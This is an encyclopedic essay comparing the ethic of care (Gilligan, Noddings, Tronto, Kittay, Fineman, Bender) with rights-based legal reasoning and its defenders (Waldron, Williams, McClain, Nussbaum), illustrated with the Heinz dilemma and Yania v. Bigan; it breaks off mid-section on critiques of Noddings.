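# The Ethic of Care as an Alternative to Rights-Based Legal Reasoning

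## Reasoning from rights and reasoning from care

Under the ethic of care, people make moral decisions by starting from needs and relationships and asking how to respond well to a particular person in a particular situation. This view developed in the United States in the early 1980s, chiefly through the work of the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher of education Nel Noddings, and feminist legal scholars soon applied it to law. The usual method in law is rights-based reasoning, which means deciding a dispute by asking what claims each party has under rules that apply equally to everyone. Some of these scholars wanted care to replace this method, while others wanted to base rights on care or have courts use both approaches.

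### Rights, duties and rules

Lawyers use the word "right" for several different things, which the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished in the 1910s. Most careful discussion goes back to his work. The central case is the claim-right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* defines it this way: X has a claim-right against Y to some act if and only if Y has a duty to X to do it. If Y has contracted to paint X's house, X's claim and Y's duty are the same relation described from each side. The duty may be to refrain from something, such as defaming X, or to provide something, such as a welfare benefit that the state must pay X.

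Rights and duties do not always match. The legal philosopher Neil MacCormick gave the example of a law that grants children a share in a dead parent's estate. The children have their right at once, but nobody has the matching duty until a court appoints an executor. In most disputes, though, anyone who claims a right must identify someone who owes something.

A right also gives its holder control. A creditor can demand payment, do nothing or forgive the debt, and no outsider can cancel the debt. The holder may even use a right badly. Ronald Dworkin argued that you may have a right to gamble your money away, even though you ought to spend it better, because it would be wrong for anyone to stop you. So a court can decide the parties' rights without deciding what a decent person in their place would have done.

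Rights usually come from general rules, which apply to classes of people or acts rather than to named individuals. Joseph, for example, has a right to his good name because everyone does. A judge who hears his defamation claim asks what the defendant published and whether it damaged Joseph's reputation. The outcome does not depend on whether Joseph is likeable, lonely or short of money.

Lawyers have several reasons for leaving such facts out and treating like cases alike. People can plan when they can foresee how a court will treat them. A judge who must decide the next similar case the same way has less room for favour or prejudice, and the loser hears a reason that would have defeated anyone else in the same position. But no two cases are alike in every respect, so somebody must first decide which differences count. H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that "treat like cases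 alike" is an empty form until this is settled. Much of the disagreement between rights and care is about which differences count, particularly whether the parties' needs and their ties to one another should.

### Kohlberg's scale

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg treated general, impartial reasoning as the highest stage of moral development. For his 1958 doctoral thesis, he presented hypothetical dilemmas to boys from middle- and lower-class families in Chicago. Crain (1985), in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*, reports that there were 72 boys, aged 10, 13 and 16, but other accounts, including Kohlberg's own, give somewhat higher numbers.

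Kohlberg (1971) sets out the most famous dilemma in full in *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education*. A man named Heinz has a wife who is dying of cancer, and a local druggist has discovered a drug that might save her. The druggist pays $200 for the radium and charges $2,000 for a small dose. Heinz asks everyone he knows for a loan but raises only about $1,000. He asks the druggist to lower the price or let him pay later, but the druggist refuses because he discovered the drug and means to make money from it. Heinz then breaks in and steals the drug. The question is whether he should have done so.

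In Hohfeld's terms, the druggist has a claim-right that nobody take his stock, and Heinz has broken the duty that goes with it. Nothing in the story gives the wife a legal claim to the drug. If she has a claim, it is a moral one, and the puzzle is whether it outweighs the druggist's.

Kohlberg was interested mainly in a boy's reasons, not in whether he answered yes or no. After asking for those reasons, his interviewers asked whether Heinz had a right to steal, whether he violated the druggist's rights, and what sentence a judge should give him. Scorers then assigned the reasoning to one of six stages, grouped two to a level, and scorers working separately largely agreed. A child who approved of the theft because Heinz wouldn't get punished was placed at the same stage as a child who condemned it because thieves go to jail. These sample replies are paraphrased from ones that Crain collects.

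| Level | Stage | What makes an act right | Typical reply about Heinz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | 1 | Obeying authority and escaping punishment | Stealing is bad because you get punished |
| | 2 | Serving one's own interests through fair exchange | He can steal it if he wants her alive, but need not if he would rather remarry |
| Conventional | 3 | Good motives and concern for people close by | He was a good man for wanting to save her |
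| | 4 | Doing one's duty and keeping social order | He meant well, but there would be chaos if everyone did this |
| Postconventional | 5 | Basic rights and democratic agreement | Her life matters more than property, so the judge should punish him lightly |
| | 6 | Universal principles of justice | Even the druggist would save her if he did not know whose place he would occupy |

Stage 6 was always more of an ideal than a finding, since Kohlberg and others failed to find people who reasoned that way consistently, and for a time he dropped it from the scoring manual. The evidence for the lower stages is stronger. *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas* (Snarey and Samuelson, 2014), a sympathetic review, concludes that people move through the stages in a fixed order and that the first four appear in virtually every culture.

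The step up from stage 3 is the most important one for the ethic of care. Kohlberg illustrated that stage with Tommy, a sixteen-year-old he had asked whether a doctor should "mercy kill" a fatally ill woman in pain. Tommy thought it might be best for her, but hesitated because of what a human being means to a family. Kohlberg objected that this reasoning gives her life no value of its own, so a woman with no husband, or with one who did not love her, would have no protection. By stage 6, in his account, a person values human life regardless of whether anyone loves the individual. His objection is a serious reason to rank impartial principle above sympathy, and it also underlies much of the case for legal rights.

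### Gilligan's answer

Gilligan had published with Kohlberg before she criticised him. Her criticism first appeared as an essay in the *Harvard Educational Review*. In *Disrupting the Story*, Gilligan (2026) says the editors printed it partly because they were tired of dealing with her. The essay became the centrepiece of her book *In a Different Voice* (1982).

Several studies had placed women typically at stage 3, where the good is what pleases or helps others. But care for others and sensitivity to their needs, as Gilligan (1985), in *In a Different Voice*, pointed out, are the very traits for which people traditionally call women good. The same traits earned them a low score on a scale that Kohlberg had built from interviews with males alone. Perhaps, then, the fault lay in the scale. (Later researchers disputed whether women really do score lower.)

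To find out what the scale might be missing, Gilligan interviewed 29 women, referred by counselling services, who were deciding whether to end a pregnancy. She let them define the moral problem themselves. They spoke of selfishness and responsibility much more than of rights, and took the problem to be how to exercise care and avoid hurting anyone. She found a progression of three levels in their answers. At the first, a woman thinks of her own survival. At the second, she equates goodness with caring for others and leaves herself out. At the third, she sees that this exclusion makes no sense and counts herself among the people she must not hurt. Care in Gilligan's mature sense therefore includes care for oneself, though critics have often taken it to mean self-sacrifice. A study of 29 women facing one kind of decision can show that this progression exists, but not how common it is or whether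 men follow it too.

The book's best-known chapter, which reappeared in *Images of Relationship* (Gilligan, 2005), focuses on how Jake and Amy, two bright eleven-year-olds from the same school class, answered the Heinz dilemma.

Jake is sure that Heinz should steal the drug, because a life is worth more than money. The druggist can make up the loss from richer patients later, but nobody can replace Heinz's wife. Jake thinks it makes no difference whether Heinz loves her. He says that "laws have mistakes", and that a judge would probably think Heinz did the right thing and should give him the lightest possible sentence. He calls the dilemma "sort of like a math problem with humans". His answers are a mixture of stages 3 and 4 on Kohlberg's scale.

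Amy doesn't think Heinz should steal the drug, "but his wife shouldn't die either". She suggests he might borrow the money. If he steals, she says, he might go to jail, and his wife might get sicker again with nobody to get her more of the drug. The couple "should really just talk it out" and find another way to raise the money. She believes that if the druggist saw what his refusal would do, he would hand over the drug and let Heinz pay later. The interviewer keeps repeating the questions, and Amy grows less sure of herself as she gathers that her answers are somehow wrong. Her score is a mixture of stages 2 and 3, a full stage below Jake's.

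Gilligan argued that the children were answering different questions. Jake thought the interviewer was asking whether Heinz should steal the drug. He saw a conflict between two values, life and property, and resolved it by ranking them. Amy assumed that Heinz must do something for his wife, and thought the question was whether he should steal the drug or find a better way to help her. She saw the problem as the druggist's refusal to help when he could keep the woman alive. A scorer using Kohlberg's manual could credit Jake for seeing things that Amy missed, but had nowhere to record the concerns that only Amy raised, such as who would look after the wife if Heinz went to prison.

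A reader could fairly complain that Amy seems to dodge the problem, since the story has already ruled out most of her options by saying that Heinz has tried to borrow the money and asked to pay later. Gilligan read Amy's answer as a search for a more adequate solution. Which reading seems right depends largely on whether one thinks the options in a moral problem are fixed from the start.

Jake and Amy also differ when the interviewer asks how to choose between responsibility to oneself and responsibility to others. Jake has a formula: one-fourth to the others and three-fourths to yourself. Amy says it depends on the situation, and asks how close the other person is and whether somebody else could help instead. Jake thinks responsibility means not throwing a rock at a window, because someone would have to pay for it, while Amy thinks it means that other people are counting on you. Rights can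 require people to help as well as not to interfere, as the legal right to the welfare benefit does, so a duty to help is not unique to care. The children differ in how they arrive at a duty, since Jake would use the same fractions for anyone and Amy first needs to know who is involved.

Gilligan chose this pair to show a problem of interpretation, not to illustrate sex differences, and she called the two outlooks complementary. Thirty years later, *The ethic of care* (Gilligan, 2013) described the different voice as "simply, a human voice".

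### What counts as care

Gilligan had described how people talk when they reason from care. In *Caring* (1984), Noddings tried to define caring itself. She began with two people, a carer and a cared-for, and asked what must happen between them for caring to occur.

The carer must first pay close, receptive attention to the other person, taking in what that person feels and wants before classifying it. Noddings called this engrossment. The carer's motives then shift towards the other's ends, which she called motivational displacement. For example, a father in a hurry sees his small daughter struggling with a shoelace. Tying it himself would serve his aim of getting them out of the door, but if he is caring for her in this sense, he feels drawn towards her aim of tying it herself.

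Finally, the cared-for has to receive the care and show it in some way, perhaps by smiling or by trying the knot again. This response is not repayment, which an infant could never make. Noddings held that without any response there is no caring relation, however admirably the carer has behaved. Carers therefore cannot tell from their good intentions alone whether they have established one.

The same condition led her to deny, in 1984, that she was obliged to care for starving children in distant countries, a conclusion many readers found hard to accept. She argued that the children's response could not reach her and that trying to care for them would mean abandoning people she already cared for. In later work she gave more weight to concern for strangers through institutions. She also distrusted principles, because a carer who turns to a rule may stop paying attention to the person.

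The political scientist Joan Tronto thought this picture of two people was too narrow. She and Berenice Fisher had defined care as everything people do to maintain, continue and repair their world so that they can live in it as well as possible, which includes a hospital cleaner's work as well as a mother's. In *Moral Boundaries* (1993), Tronto divided care into four phases and matched each with a moral quality. Suppose an old man who lives alone has stopped cooking.

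- **Caring about.** Somebody has to notice that he is not eating, which takes *attentiveness*.
- **Taking care of.** Somebody has to accept that it falls to them to act. This is *responsibility*, which Tronto kept apart from obligation: a contract fixes an obligation in advance, whereas responsibility can fall on a neighbour who never promised anything.
- **Care-giving.** Somebody has to make the meals, and make them properly. A kind helper who brings food he cannot chew lacks *competence*, and his need remains.
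- **Care-receiving.** The man eats, or leaves the plate and explains why. *Responsiveness* means attending to what he expresses, which may not be what the helper would feel in his place.

In *Caring Democracy* (2013), Tronto added a fifth phase, caring with, in which citizens take on the work of care together. Its moral quality is *solidarity*, and it depends on trust and on respect between people who differ. Different people often carry out different phases. A daughter may notice a need, a council may pay for help and a badly paid aide may cook, and the care can fail at any point. That makes her account easier than Noddings's to apply to an agency or a court, where the person who decides may never meet the person in need.

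The table compares the two ways of reasoning in their typical forms. The legal scholar Robin West criticised its picture of the rights-holder, which she called the separation thesis.

| | Rights-based legal reasoning | Ethic of care |
|---|---|---|
| Starting question | What does each party owe the other under rules that apply to everyone? | What does this person need, and who can respond well? |
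| Picture of the person | A separate individual with interests and choices to protect | Someone in relationships, who depends on others and has others depending on them |
| Typical failure | The druggist keeps within his rights and the woman dies | The carer neglects strangers, or mistakes their own wishes for the other person's needs |

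## The case for building law on care

Anyone who designs a legal system has to make assumptions about the people who will live under it. In "Jurisprudence and Gender" (1988), Robin West argued that nearly all American legal theorists had made the same assumption, and that it was untrue of women. If she was right, judges could not fix the problem by adding sympathy to the existing rules, because lawmakers had written those rules with men in mind.

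### West's argument

West used the term "separation thesis" for the assumption that human beings are first of all separate individuals. She accepted that each person has their own body, but she objected to theorists treating this as the central fact about people and assuming that relationships form later. She found the thesis in writers who agreed on little else. The libertarian Robert Nozick based his case for a minimal state on the idea that individuals have separate lives, while Roberto Unger, on the communitarian left, described consciousness as the experience of being cut off.

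Theorists who start from separateness conclude that a person wants the freedom to pursue his own ends and fears that other people will destroy him while pursuing theirs. Liberal lawyers offer him rights, which keep others at a distance. The critical legal studies movement, a group of left-wing scholars, objected that separate people are also lonely and long for community. West thought these critics still started from separation, since nobody longs for a connection they already have.

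West argued next that women's lives do not fit this picture. During pregnancy, it is hard to say where one human being stops and another begins. She named intercourse, menstruation and breastfeeding as other ways women's bodies connect them, actually or potentially, to other lives. She added the ties women form by raising children, which Gilligan had described.

Feminists disagreed about whether this connection was good for women. Catharine MacKinnon, the leading radical feminist in American law, offered a theory of power in which male domination is most fully expressed in sexuality. West's alternative became known as cultural feminism (Halley 2015). West believed both camps had described something real, and she compared their accounts with those of the male theorists.

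| Whose account | What people value or long for | What they fear |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal legal theorists | Autonomy | Destruction by other people |
| Critical legal scholars | Community | Isolation |
| Cultural feminists | Intimacy | Separation from those they care for |
| Radical feminists | A self and a life of their own | Invasion of the body and of that life |

West concluded that legislators and judges had built the law around the hopes and fears of men. In most American states before the late 1970s, a husband who forced his wife to have sex did not legally commit rape. A woman who spent ten years raising children earned no wage and built up no pension of her own. Lawyers who defended abortion as a matter of privacy left out what it is like for a woman to have another life growing inside her without her consent.

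The step from women's bodies to women's values is the weakest part of West's argument, and critics called it gender essentialist. Not all women become pregnant, and many men organise their lives around the people they look after. But the marital rape exemption was a serious gap in the criminal law whether or not women share a nature. West's examples support the narrower conclusion that lawmakers had overlooked some common and serious harms because few of them had suffered such harms.

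West did not propose to abolish rights either. She wanted to reform the law on rape, sexual harassment and reproduction, but she wanted women to describe their injuries in their own terms first. Lawyers had usually won protection for women by comparing an injury to one that men already recognised. They treated harassment at work, for instance, as a form of employment discrimination, which gave victims a remedy but captured little of what was wrong with the harassment itself. Scales, in *The Emergence of Feminist Jurisprudence* (1986), saw a similar habit among feminist lawyers, whose training had taught them to want abstract, universal rules. West hoped that lawyers would eventually develop a "humanist" jurisprudence that took account of both sexes. In *Caring for Justice* (1997), she argued that judges need both care and justice.

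### Dependency without the claim about sex

The philosopher Eva Kittay and the law professor Martha Fineman also thought that lawmakers had misdescribed the people they made laws for, but their arguments did not rely on a theory of women's nature. Everyone begins life as an infant who would die without help. Most people are seriously ill at some point, and many become frail. Somebody has to look after them, and a legal system that treats adults as independent leaves out both the people who need care and the people who provide it.

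Kittay called this labour "dependency work". In *Love's Labor* (1999) she drew partly on her life with her daughter Sesha, who has severe cognitive disabilities and needs help with almost everything. She noticed that people who do such work full-time become dependent themselves. They cannot easily earn a living, so they rely on a partner, an employer or the state. They also bargain from a weak position. A woman looking after her father cannot seriously threaten to walk out, as a factory worker can, if he would go unfed.

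Kittay's main target was John Rawls, the most influential liberal philosopher of the period. Rawls asked what principles of justice people would choose if they did not know what place they would occupy in society, a test close to the one Kohlberg used for stage 6. He assumed that everyone was a fully cooperating member of society over a complete life. Kittay objected that nobody is. A philosopher who first works out fair terms for independent adults, and leaves children and disabled people until later, has already settled how much the adults' time is worth and who is free to work.

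The difficulty shows up in neutral rules. Suppose a company dismisses anyone who is late five times. One employee lives alone and is always punctual. Another is just as good at the job but looks after a father with dementia, who sometimes makes her late by refusing to get dressed. The company treats them alike, and the carer loses her job. To win a discrimination claim, she would have to show that the company had treated her worse because of a characteristic the law protects, and in many places being a carer is not one.

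Kittay's remedy was a principle she called *doulia*, after the doula who looks after a new mother so that the mother can look after her baby. The carer meets the dependent person's needs, and other people have a duty to see that the carer's own needs are met. The American Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993 provided some of this support by letting many employees take up to twelve weeks off to care for a close relative. But the leave is unpaid, and the Act does not cover small private employers. Kittay objected that carers without savings or a partner's wage could hardly use it. Her principle gives carers a new right, which is a claim on society for support.

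In *The Neutered Mother* (1995), Fineman proposed abolishing marriage as a legal category. Family law would instead protect the bond between a caretaker and a dependent, modelled on mother and child, and direct benefits to that pair. Couples could still hold weddings and sign contracts, but the state would give them no privileges for being a couple. If one partner hit the other, ordinary criminal and tort law would apply. Fineman argued that the state had been subsidising a relationship between adults in the hope that care would take place within it, and that it would do better to support the care directly.

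Fineman later shifted her focus from dependency to vulnerability, by which she meant every human being's constant exposure to injury, illness and misfortune. In "The Vulnerable Subject" (2008), she argued that people differ mainly in their resilience, which they get largely from institutions such as schools, employers and banks. If two men lose their jobs on the same day, one who has savings, a good education and health insurance can recover from a loss that ruins the other. Fineman did not reject laws against discrimination, but she thought that lawyers who asked only whether the state had treated some group worse would never ask why the second man had so little to fall back on.

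Fineman's theory would require a much more active state than American constitutional law does, since the Supreme Court held in *DeShaney* (1989) that a county had no constitutional duty to protect a child from his violent father. It also gives officials little guidance on whom to help first, because it treats everybody as vulnerable, and an official with a mandate to make people resilient may interfere heavily in their lives. Fineman answered that the state is never really absent, since it already decides who is secure when it enforces inheritance and charters companies, and that it should therefore answer for the results. That is a good reply to people who want the state to stay out altogether, but it does not settle priorities. Kittay's principle is easier to apply, because a court or a benefits office can usually find out who is looking after whom.

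### A drowning in a strip mine

Leslie Bender applied the ethic of care to tort law, the rules on who must compensate whom for an injury. American judges have made most of these rules case by case, and in *An Overview of Feminist Torts Scholarship*, Bender (1993) thought this made them unusually open to feminist reform. She focused on one of the harshest, the rule that a person generally has no legal duty to rescue a stranger, even when the rescue would be easy and safe.

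Law students often learn the rule from *Yania v. Bigan*, which the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania decided in 1959. John Bigan was strip-mining coal and had cut trenches in his land. One trench had walls sixteen to eighteen feet high and held eight to ten feet of water. Joseph Yania, who ran another strip mine, and Boyd Ross came to discuss business with Bigan, who asked them to help him start a pump. Yania jumped from the top of the wall into the water and drowned. His widow sued, saying that Bigan had taunted her husband into jumping, had failed to warn him and had then done nothing to save him.

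The court dismissed her claim without a trial. Yania was a mentally competent adult, so the judges did not accept that taunts had made Bigan responsible for the jump. The danger was also obvious to Yania. Bigan had a moral duty to help when he saw Yania in the water, but no legal duty. In Hohfeld's terms, Yania had no claim-right to a rescue because Bigan had no duty to attempt one.

Judges have made exceptions, and Life of the Law's *Wait, What?* (2013) lists the main ones. A person may have to act because of a special relationship with the victim, as a teacher has with a student, or with whoever is causing the harm, as a parent has with a child. Someone who created the danger, even innocently, may also have to act, and so may someone who has already begun to help. This last exception has an odd result. If Bigan had thrown Yania a rope and carelessly let go of it, the widow would have had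 a stronger case than she had against a man who stood and watched. (Many states now have Good Samaritan laws that protect some helpers from being sued.)

In "A Lawyer's Primer on Feminist Theory and Tort" (1988), Bender proposed replacing this patchwork with a general duty. Courts would ask whether the defendant had shown the "conscious care and concern of a responsible neighbor or social acquaintance", limited to what the defendant could do in the circumstances. She argued that people depend on one another, and that a drowning stranger probably has family and friends who will suffer from the death too. A judge who sees only two unconnected individuals therefore misses much of the harm, including harm to survivors like Yania's widow, who brought the suit over his death.

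Under Bender's rule, the judges in *Yania* would have needed to know whether Bigan could swim, whether there was a rope or a plank near the pump, what Ross did, and how long Yania was in the water. The old rule made these facts irrelevant. Bigan would not have had to jump into a flooded trench if he was a poor swimmer, but he could not have stood by with a rope in reach. The widow's claim would have gone to trial. She might still have lost, since a plaintiff in a negligence case ordinarily has to show that proper care would probably have prevented the death.

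The usual defence of the old rule appeals to liberty. As the textbook *Tort Law* (2016) explains, the law holds people liable for actions that harm others but does not compel them to act for someone else's benefit. *The Duty To Rescue, or How Kind Are Strangers?* (2009), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, adds the objections that statutes requiring rescue do not work and that ambitious prosecutors would misuse them. Rescue can also be dangerous. The post gives the example of Charles Schulze, a Washington lawyer who collapsed and died after diving into the sea off Florida to save two drowning children. A law that led more people to attempt such rescues could cause more deaths.

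Bender limits the duty, which addresses much of this. Nobody would have had to do what Schulze did, and the duty to rescue is quite light in some other legal systems. France and Germany punish people who fail to give help they could have given without serious risk. Vermont has had a similar law since the 1960s, with a maximum fine of $100. But these laws also weaken Bender's case. Legislators passed them without adopting an ethic of care, and someone who believes in individual rights can still believe that a drowning man has a right to help.

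Bender's standard is also less definite than a duty of easy rescue. Jurors would have to decide how much a responsible neighbour would have done, and people disagree about what neighbours owe each other. It is also unclear how many lives the change would save. Gary Schwartz, in *Feminist Approaches to Tort Law*, criticised feminist writers on rescue and other torts for neglecting the relevant empirical evidence. The law professor David Hyman later collected such evidence in "Rescue Without Law" (2006) and found that Americans very rarely refuse an easy rescue and often attempt hazardous ones. Bender's argument is therefore strongest when applied to the rare cases like *Yania*. A court that says a man did nothing legally wrong by watching another drown is also taking a moral position, and few people share it.

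She had proposed that courts judge all careless conduct, not only failures to rescue, by whether the defendant showed enough care for other people's safety, instead of asking whether a reasonable person would have acted the same way. By 1993 she had softened this position, writing that reason had its place in tort law and that caring about others was part of reasoning well.

Bender remained more radical about companies whose products injure large numbers of people. In *Changing the Values in Tort Law* (Bender, 1989), she argued that courts should stop discussing injuries mainly in terms of costs and efficiency. She also wanted to ease the burden of proof on victims. If a plaintiff had been exposed to a company's product and could show probable cause to believe that it had made her ill, the company would pay her medical expenses and lost wages before she had proved the whole of her case.

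*From Gender Difference to Feminist Solidarity* (Bender, 1990) raises but does not answer the questions of whether law needs rights and general rules to stay predictable and stable, and whether a care perspective would lead to chaos. This is a large gap in a proposal to rebuild tort law, because Bigan needs to know what the law requires of him while Yania is still in the water, before any jury has ruled.

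### From winning to meeting needs

Bender proposed changing the rule for deciding lawsuits. Carrie Menkel-Meadow, a law professor who helped found the American field of dispute resolution, wanted lawyers to settle more disputes without asking a judge to pick a winner. In "Portia in a Different Voice" (1985), she reread Jake and Amy as two kinds of lawyer. Jake approaches the Heinz dilemma as a judge would, while Amy is more like a mediator, a neutral person who helps the parties reach their own agreement but cannot impose one.

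Menkel-Meadow had set out the method a year earlier, in "Toward Another View of Legal Negotiation". She argued that lawyers tend to bargain over what a court could award, which is usually money. Suppose a nurse buys a used car that breaks down within a week. She demands $8,000 and the dealer offers $2,000, so their lawyers settle on $5,000 and neither client is happy. A lawyer following Menkel-Meadow would first ask why the parties want what they are asking for. The nurse has to get to her night shifts. The dealer is short of cash and worried about his reputation, but he has a mechanic and twenty other cars. He could lend her a car that evening and replace hers by the end of the month, which might suit them both better than any sum between $2,000 and $8,000. They may still have to argue about who pays for the taxis she has already taken, but that is a much smaller dispute.

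This way of working has a lot in common with the ethic of care, but it does not require the nurse and the dealer to care about each other. Menkel-Meadow's later defence of it, in *When Litigation is Not the Only Way*, hardly depends on care. She relied on the philosopher Stuart Hampshire, who thought that people would always hold incompatible ideas of the good. If they will never agree about how to live, they need fair ways of managing their conflicts, and she counted mediation among them. *What's Gender Got to Do with It?* (1996), her review of Tronto's *Moral Boundaries*, warned that anyone who wants to require care of everyone faces enormous difficulties in theory and practice.

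Critics worried that mediation would put pressure on the weaker party to settle. Owen Fiss made the general argument in "Against Settlement" (1984). An injured worker who cannot pay the rent may accept a small sum now instead of waiting for a larger one, and a company can exploit this. In "The Mediation Alternative" (1991), Trina Grillo found a more troubling problem in California, where the law required parents who disagreed about custody to try mediation. A mother who puts relationships first may give up too much when she bargains with a man who does not, even though mediation was supposed to suit the habits that Gilligan admired in her.

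Love, a mediation scholar and an admirer of Menkel-Meadow, asks what should happen when the norms of mediation threaten a woman's rights, or when a mediator focuses on the future and neglects a terrible past. Her example is a hypothetical mediation between Ziba, an underage bride, and Ahmed, her controlling husband. A mediator might well get them to agree, but the agreement could leave a child in a marriage that should never have taken place.

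Menkel-Meadow defended settlement only for some cases, and said so in the subtitle of a 1995 article, "A Philosophical and Democratic Defense of Settlement (In Some Cases)". Her defenders can also point out that the great majority of American civil cases end without a trial, many of them in private deals between lawyers, so a poor plaintiff who avoids mediation may face the same pressure without a neutral person present. Mediators can ask about violence beforehand, let each party bring a lawyer, and end the session if either party is frightened.

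These safeguards help only if the weaker party can turn to a court instead. Ziba can turn down Ahmed's terms if she knows that a judge would end the marriage and protect her from him. If no court would do that, she has little choice but to take what he offers, however patiently the mediator listens to her.

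## The case for keeping rights first

Ziba's need for a court's backing illustrates a general defence of rights that the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron set out in "When Justice Replaces Affection" (1988). He accepted much of what defenders of care believe about good relationships, including that people in them seldom think about their rights. He argued that they need rights anyway, because affection sometimes ends and nobody knows in advance when.

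### A net under the marriage

Waldron began with a disagreement between Kant and Hegel about marriage. Kant had described it as a contract that gives each spouse rights over the other. Hegel found this shameful, since a couple who treat each other as parties to a contract seem to have missed the point of marrying. Waldron thought Hegel was right about happy couples, but that Kant had seen what the law is for. Spouses pool their money, give up jobs and have children together, so each can badly hurt the other if they stop loving each other. Rules on property, maintenance and custody settle what they owe each other when neither feels generous.

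These rules also matter to couples who never use them. A woman who knows that a court would give her a share of the house takes less of a risk if she stops work for ten years to raise children. Without that assurance, she would be wise to keep her job and her own bank account. On Waldron's account, rights make it safer for people to trust each other.

He thought impersonal rules helped people begin relationships as well as leave them, and his example was *Romeo and Juliet*. All the lovers' ties ran through two families who hated each other, and Verona gave them no other basis for living openly as a couple, so they had to rely on a friar and a sleeping potion.

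Waldron offered no data, but economists have since studied one such right. From about 1970, most American states began to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. In "Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law" (2006), Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers compared states that made the change at different times. They found that domestic violence fell by around 30 per cent and that fewer women killed themselves. One likely reason is that some husbands behaved better once their wives could leave. But Stevenson (2007) also found that newlyweds in these states were less likely to put a spouse through college or have a child early in the marriage, whatever the state's rules on dividing property. The right to leave made marriage safer, as Waldron would expect, but it seems to have made couples more cautious about investing in each other, the opposite of what he hoped.

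Other philosophers think he kept love and rights too far apart. He wrote that a spouse who claims a right to be relieved of childcare signals "the opening of hostilities". Kleingeld and Anderson (2014) reply in *Justice as a Family Value* that this depends on what the couple want. If both want to divide the work fairly, a spouse who has forgotten to do so may be glad of the reminder. Parents also try to be fair when they hand out sweets, and we don't take this as a sign that they love their children less.

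Kleingeld and Anderson draw on the work of Stephanie Wiesmann, who interviewed couples before the birth of their first child and again about a year after it. The couples said at first that their division of housework had happened naturally. Most ended up with a much less equal division than they had intended. The few who had discussed it openly came closer to their plans and were more satisfied. The interviews do not support the fear that talk of fairness drives out love, though they do not prove that the discussions helped, since those few couples may have got on better to begin with.

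Sicilia (2026), in *Love, Fairness, and Sharing a Life*, cites research showing that women do much more household and emotional work than men and get less leisure and emotional support in return. She argues that if two people aim to share a life, they must divide its burdens fairly, so a partner who leaves most of the work to the other is also failing to love her well. This is a good reason to bring fairness into the home before anything has gone wrong. It does not replace Waldron's safety net of rights, because the argument will not persuade a husband who no longer cares about sharing a life.

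### The language of lease

Waldron's couple start out trusting each other, whereas Patricia Williams, a Black American legal scholar, wrote about people whom others do not trust to begin with. Her opponents were critical legal scholars, the left-wing group whose longing for community West had described. Roithmayr (2000), in *Left Over Rights*, explains that Duncan Kennedy, Mark Tushnet and Peter Gabel thought lawyers could use rights to argue for opposite results on the same issue, and that rights made a conservative legal order look fair. Some scholars wanted to talk about the needs of oppressed people rather than their rights.

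Williams (1987), in *Alchemical Notes*, answered with a story about herself and Gabel, who were teaching a contracts class together while both looked for apartments in New York. Gabel gave a $900 cash deposit to people he had just met and got no lease, receipt or keys, because he felt that a handshake and a good conversation created more trust than a form would. The landlords kept their word. Williams rented from friends but still signed a long, carefully negotiated lease.

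Gabel and Williams were both trying to win a landlord's trust. Gabel, a white man, could expect strangers to take his informality as friendliness. Williams expected many people to see a Black woman as unreliable and probably poor, so she reassured them by showing that she could "speak the language of lease". She also had reasons to distrust closeness without rights. Her great-great-grandmother was a child when a white lawyer bought her. He fathered a child by her, and she lived near him and depended on him completely, but she had no claim that he was bound to respect. Given that history, dealing with a landlord at arm's length is a gain.

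Williams thought that talk of needs had served Black Americans badly, because they had been describing their needs for generations with little political result. A family that tells a county official it needs food is appealing to his kindness, but if the law entitles the family to food stamps, the official has to justify a refusal.

Landlords ought to give Williams the same trust they gave Gabel, as a defender of care could argue, but she needs somewhere to live in the meantime. The lease could not have helped her with a landlord who refused to rent to her at all. For that she would have needed the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which bans racial discrimination in most housing. Williams did not think such laws had made Black Americans equal. She wanted lawmakers to extend rights much further, and she objected to white scholars giving up on rights just as Black people were beginning to hold them.

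### Separate but not self-sufficient

West criticised liberals for assuming that people are first of all separate individuals. Linda McClain replied in "'Atomistic Man' Revisited" (1992) that liberals can value separate persons without supposing that anyone is self-sufficient. Kant held that people have a duty to help others in need, partly because everyone will need help at some time. Rawls described society as a system of cooperation. When he insisted on the "separateness of persons", he was objecting to utilitarians, who add up everyone's welfare and may accept one person's misery if others gain enough.

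In *The sleep of reason*, Nussbaum (1996) explained why women especially should want this protection. When food is short in a family, the women often eat less, and when only some sick children can see a doctor, the girls often stay at home. Amartya Sen estimated that 100 million more women would have been alive if women had received the same nutrition and health care as men. An official who asks only how each household is doing may miss this. Nussbaum concluded that liberal thinkers had not been "individualist enough" about the family. Even Rawls had imagined heads of households choosing principles on behalf of their wives and children. In a 2008 article, Nussbaum replied directly to West and defended a "radical liberalism".

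The marital rape exemption, one of West's best examples, fits Nussbaum's diagnosis that women have had too little separateness at least as well as it fits West's own. English and American lawyers had long taught that marriage merged a wife's legal identity with her husband's, and that by marrying she had given permanent consent to sex. *Autonomy and Community in Feminist Legal Thought* argues similarly against West that women have often held a subordinate place in their communities and first need to develop a sense of their own autonomy.

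McClain and Nussbaum show that liberals can recognise dependency, but not that they usually have done so. John Stuart Mill condemned marital rape in 1869, and most American states took more than a century to make it a crime. Respect for each person's separate worth also does not settle Kittay's question of who should stay at home with a sick child.

McClain also warned that a legal duty to aid based on care "might threaten women's reproductive freedom" (quoted in Judges, 1995, *Taking Care Seriously*). If courts adopted Bender's rule and required Bigan to help Yania because people depend on one another, an opponent of abortion could argue that a foetus depends on a pregnant woman far more completely than Yania depended on Bigan.

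Judges answers that a full ethic of care would also require people to care for the woman. The women at Gilligan's third level, who cared for themselves too, would agree. Bender could add that she limited the duty she proposed to what a person could do in the circumstances. But somebody still has to weigh the woman's needs against the claims made for the foetus. If she has a right to choose, she does the weighing herself and does not have to persuade a court that her reasons are caring enough. Judges wants to keep the right and use considerations of care to decide how far it extends. In 2022 the Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* and ended the constitutional right they were all defending, so a right may not be available when someone needs it.

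### Carers who cannot stop

In 1990 the feminist philosophy journal *Hypatia* published three criticisms of Noddings's *Caring*, all partly about the risk that other people would exploit the carer. Noddings had asked carers to take on another person's aims as their own, and had often used a mother with a small child as her model. Sarah Hoagland thought this was a poor model for relations between adults. A husband, unlike an infant, can return the care he receives, and a wife who never expects him to may spend her life serving him.

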